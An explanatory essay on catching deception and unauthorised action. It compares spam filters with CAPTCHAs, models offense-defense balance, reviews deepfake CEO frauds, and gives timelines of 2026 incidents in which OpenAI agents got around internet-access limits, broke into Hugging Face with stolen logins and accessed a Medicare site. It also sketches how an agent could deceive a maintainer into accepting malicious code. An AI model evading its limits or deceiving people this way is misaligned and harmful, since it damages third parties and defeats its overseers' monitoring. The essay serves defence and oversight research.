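Developers have an advantage because every copy of a model shares the same training. If one copy deceives its overseer, the developer has reason to suspect all of them and can withdraw them together. But this only helps if someone acts on the evidence. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach began. Staff traced the activity to a test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

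### Spam filters and CAPTCHAs

Defenders have done much better against email spam than with CAPTCHAs based on distorted text, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Google reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. In 2014, Google reported that AI could solve even the hardest distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy.

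Spam filters have several advantages. An email provider sees an enormous number of messages, and its users report much of the spam it misses. It can judge the sender's address and history as well as the words, so a spammer who loses a trusted address has to build up a new one's reputation. Spammers also earn very little unless they send many messages, and sending millions is itself suspicious.

A CAPTCHA relied on a task that people could do and programs couldn't. Designers could not keep making the puzzles harder, because people had to solve them too. A program that failed could also usually try again. In 2014, Google responded by looking at how visitors behaved and showing a puzzle only when it was still unsure about them.

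A detector that analyses a caller's face has much the same weakness as the old puzzles, because it works only while generators keep making some recognisable mistake. Calling back on a known number is closer to checking a sender's identity. The success against spam shouldn't be overstated, because Google's figures describe its own service more than a decade ago, and an average is little guide to how filters handle the rare message written for a particular victim. The South China Morning Post reported that the fraud against Arup began with such a message.

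### When both sides spend more

AI may let attackers and defenders do far more work for the same money. To see who would gain, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled a search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. With *N* flaws in total, and enough effort to find *A* of them for the attacker and *D* for the defender, the expected number the attacker can use is

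$$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

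For this to happen, the defender must find nearly all the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. It also helps if both sides find the same flaws, because the defender is then more likely to have already fixed whatever the attacker finds. Similarity between AI systems makes a panel of AI checkers less reliable, but it could help here if attackers and defenders use similar tools.

Missile defence works differently in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis. Each incoming missile needs its own interceptors, and some interceptors miss. If both sides fire twice as many, twice as many missiles get through. The defender could prevent that increase only by filling the sky with interceptors, which they consider doubtful.

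They leave phishing to future work, so applying the model to deception is speculative. But both patterns seem relevant. A company has a limited number of ways to authorise a payment and can secure them all. Misleading messages are more like missiles, because nobody can list them all in advance and a service has to check each one. If it misses 1%, 10 out of 1,000 get through, and 10,000 out of a million, even if the service has expanded enough to check every message.

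Defenders also have to spend more to gain from extra spending, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that some companies may not invest in security while attackers improve. A large bank might reach the point where extra effort favours defence long before a small hospital does. Research meant for defenders can also help attackers, since both can use a tool that finds flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that many questions remain about how to shift the balance towards defence.

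### Three frauds and how people noticed them

In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany and asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. He arranged the payment. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and later that day they asked for a second payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he grew suspicious and did not pay again. The criminals had time to move the first payment through Mexico, and the firm's insurer covered the loss.

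Accounts differ on how Arup discovered its much larger fraud. Help Net Security reports that financial reconciliation revealed it weeks later. But Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, writes that the employee realised what had happened after checking with head office, and that the company began investigating about a week after the fraudsters first contacted him. The South China Morning Post similarly puts the first message in mid-January 2024 and the 15 transfers within one week. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Discovery therefore more likely took about a week than several weeks, but it still came too late to stop any of the transfers.

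Hong Kong police also said that the fraudsters had prerecorded the fake video and that it involved no dialogue with the victim, so almost any unexpected question might have exposed it. Prakash suggests asking a caller to turn their head or pick up a pencil. That would have worked here too, but a better generator could probably fake either movement on request.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive detected a deception while it was still under way. He had received messages and then a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that the accent was convincing but that slight mechanical intonations made him suspicious. To check, he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

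Help Net Security emphasises that people, not automated detectors, caught all three frauds. This suggests that a defence should make it easy for an employee to pause and check, even when the caller appears to be the boss. It doesn't prove that detectors are useless, because newspapers are less likely to report a call that software blocked, and the companies may not have been using a detector.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

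In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had evidence of a problem long before it understood how serious the problem was.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get around limits on its internet access |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
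| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised service offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and stops the tests |

OpenAI linked the breach to its agents nine days after it began and 55 days after agents reached the internet. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

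More accurate detection might not have prevented this. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and that the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. It also believes its product monitoring would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have not reviewed the earlier warnings in the same way.

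The delay was longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' behaviour. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, and the agency alerted Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives these dates.

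The government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent saw internal file names and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. OpenAI said it needed the 30 days between discovery and notification to establish the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then sent its notice to a public mailbox.

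Government agencies can also be slow to report breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an audit found that Services Australia had taken at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator. Later coverage found fault with both the government and OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra, and its *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short".

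### Deception or unauthorised action?

The three frauds were clearly deception, because people used false identities to get money. In the Medicare incident, the agent gained access without permission, but nobody has reported that it made anyone believe something false, so it doesn't appear to have been deception based on the published facts.

The Hugging Face breach is a less clear case of deception. The agents used other people's login details, so they misrepresented themselves to computers, but OpenAI's account does not describe them lying to its staff or to Hugging Face's. They were looking for answers to the test, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". "Unauthorised action" describes the breach better than "deception", although the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

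An agent with similar skills could use them to deceive. For example, it could invent an identity to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, which would mean causing a false belief to serve a goal. The maintainer would be in much the same position as the Ferrari executive, because the plan would fail unless a person approved the request.

This distinction affects which defence would help. A lie detector can't catch an agent that never makes a false statement, whereas limits on access can stop an agent whether or not it lies. Logs of agents' actions help in both cases, but only if the agents can't alter them and someone reads them.

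### When late discovery still helps

| Case | Who discovered it | How late | What remained to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm | The executive | After one payment, apparently the same day | A second payment |
| Arup | The employee, by checking with head office | About a week after first contact | Any further transfers |
| Ferrari | The executive | Before any payment | Everything |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI made the link nine days after the breach began | Login details not yet replaced, and other possible targets |
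| Medicare website | OpenAI | 54 days, plus 30 before it told the agency | The security of the site and of others like it |

These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can include only incidents that somebody discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review, and without that review the access might never have been discovered.

Late discovery still helps if the harm is continuing. Arup lost HK$200 million in 15 transfers over about a week. If the transfers were equal and evenly spread, discovering the fraud after one day would have saved roughly HK$170 million. Late discovery can also protect other people. OpenAI reported the flaws in the compromised software to its maker, and by 25 July had stopped using the model mainly responsible. But the energy firm's money had already left the country, and changing a password doesn't make copied files secret again.

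An organisation can gain time by delaying the irreversible step. By Ho and colleagues' measure of delay, postponing the victim's decision by a day helps as much as receiving the warning a day earlier. A 24-hour hold on unusual payments would probably have saved the energy firm's €220,000. At Arup, it might have stopped only the last two or so transfers. A week-long hold would be impractical for most businesses, so large payments would still need a callback.

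Developers can use the same approach by testing a model before giving it access to anything important, and by keeping older versions of code so that they can undo the model's changes. This becomes harder once other work depends on the model. If a developer learns that a model deceived its overseers months ago, the developer has to withdraw it and also recheck the code it wrote and any other models it approved.
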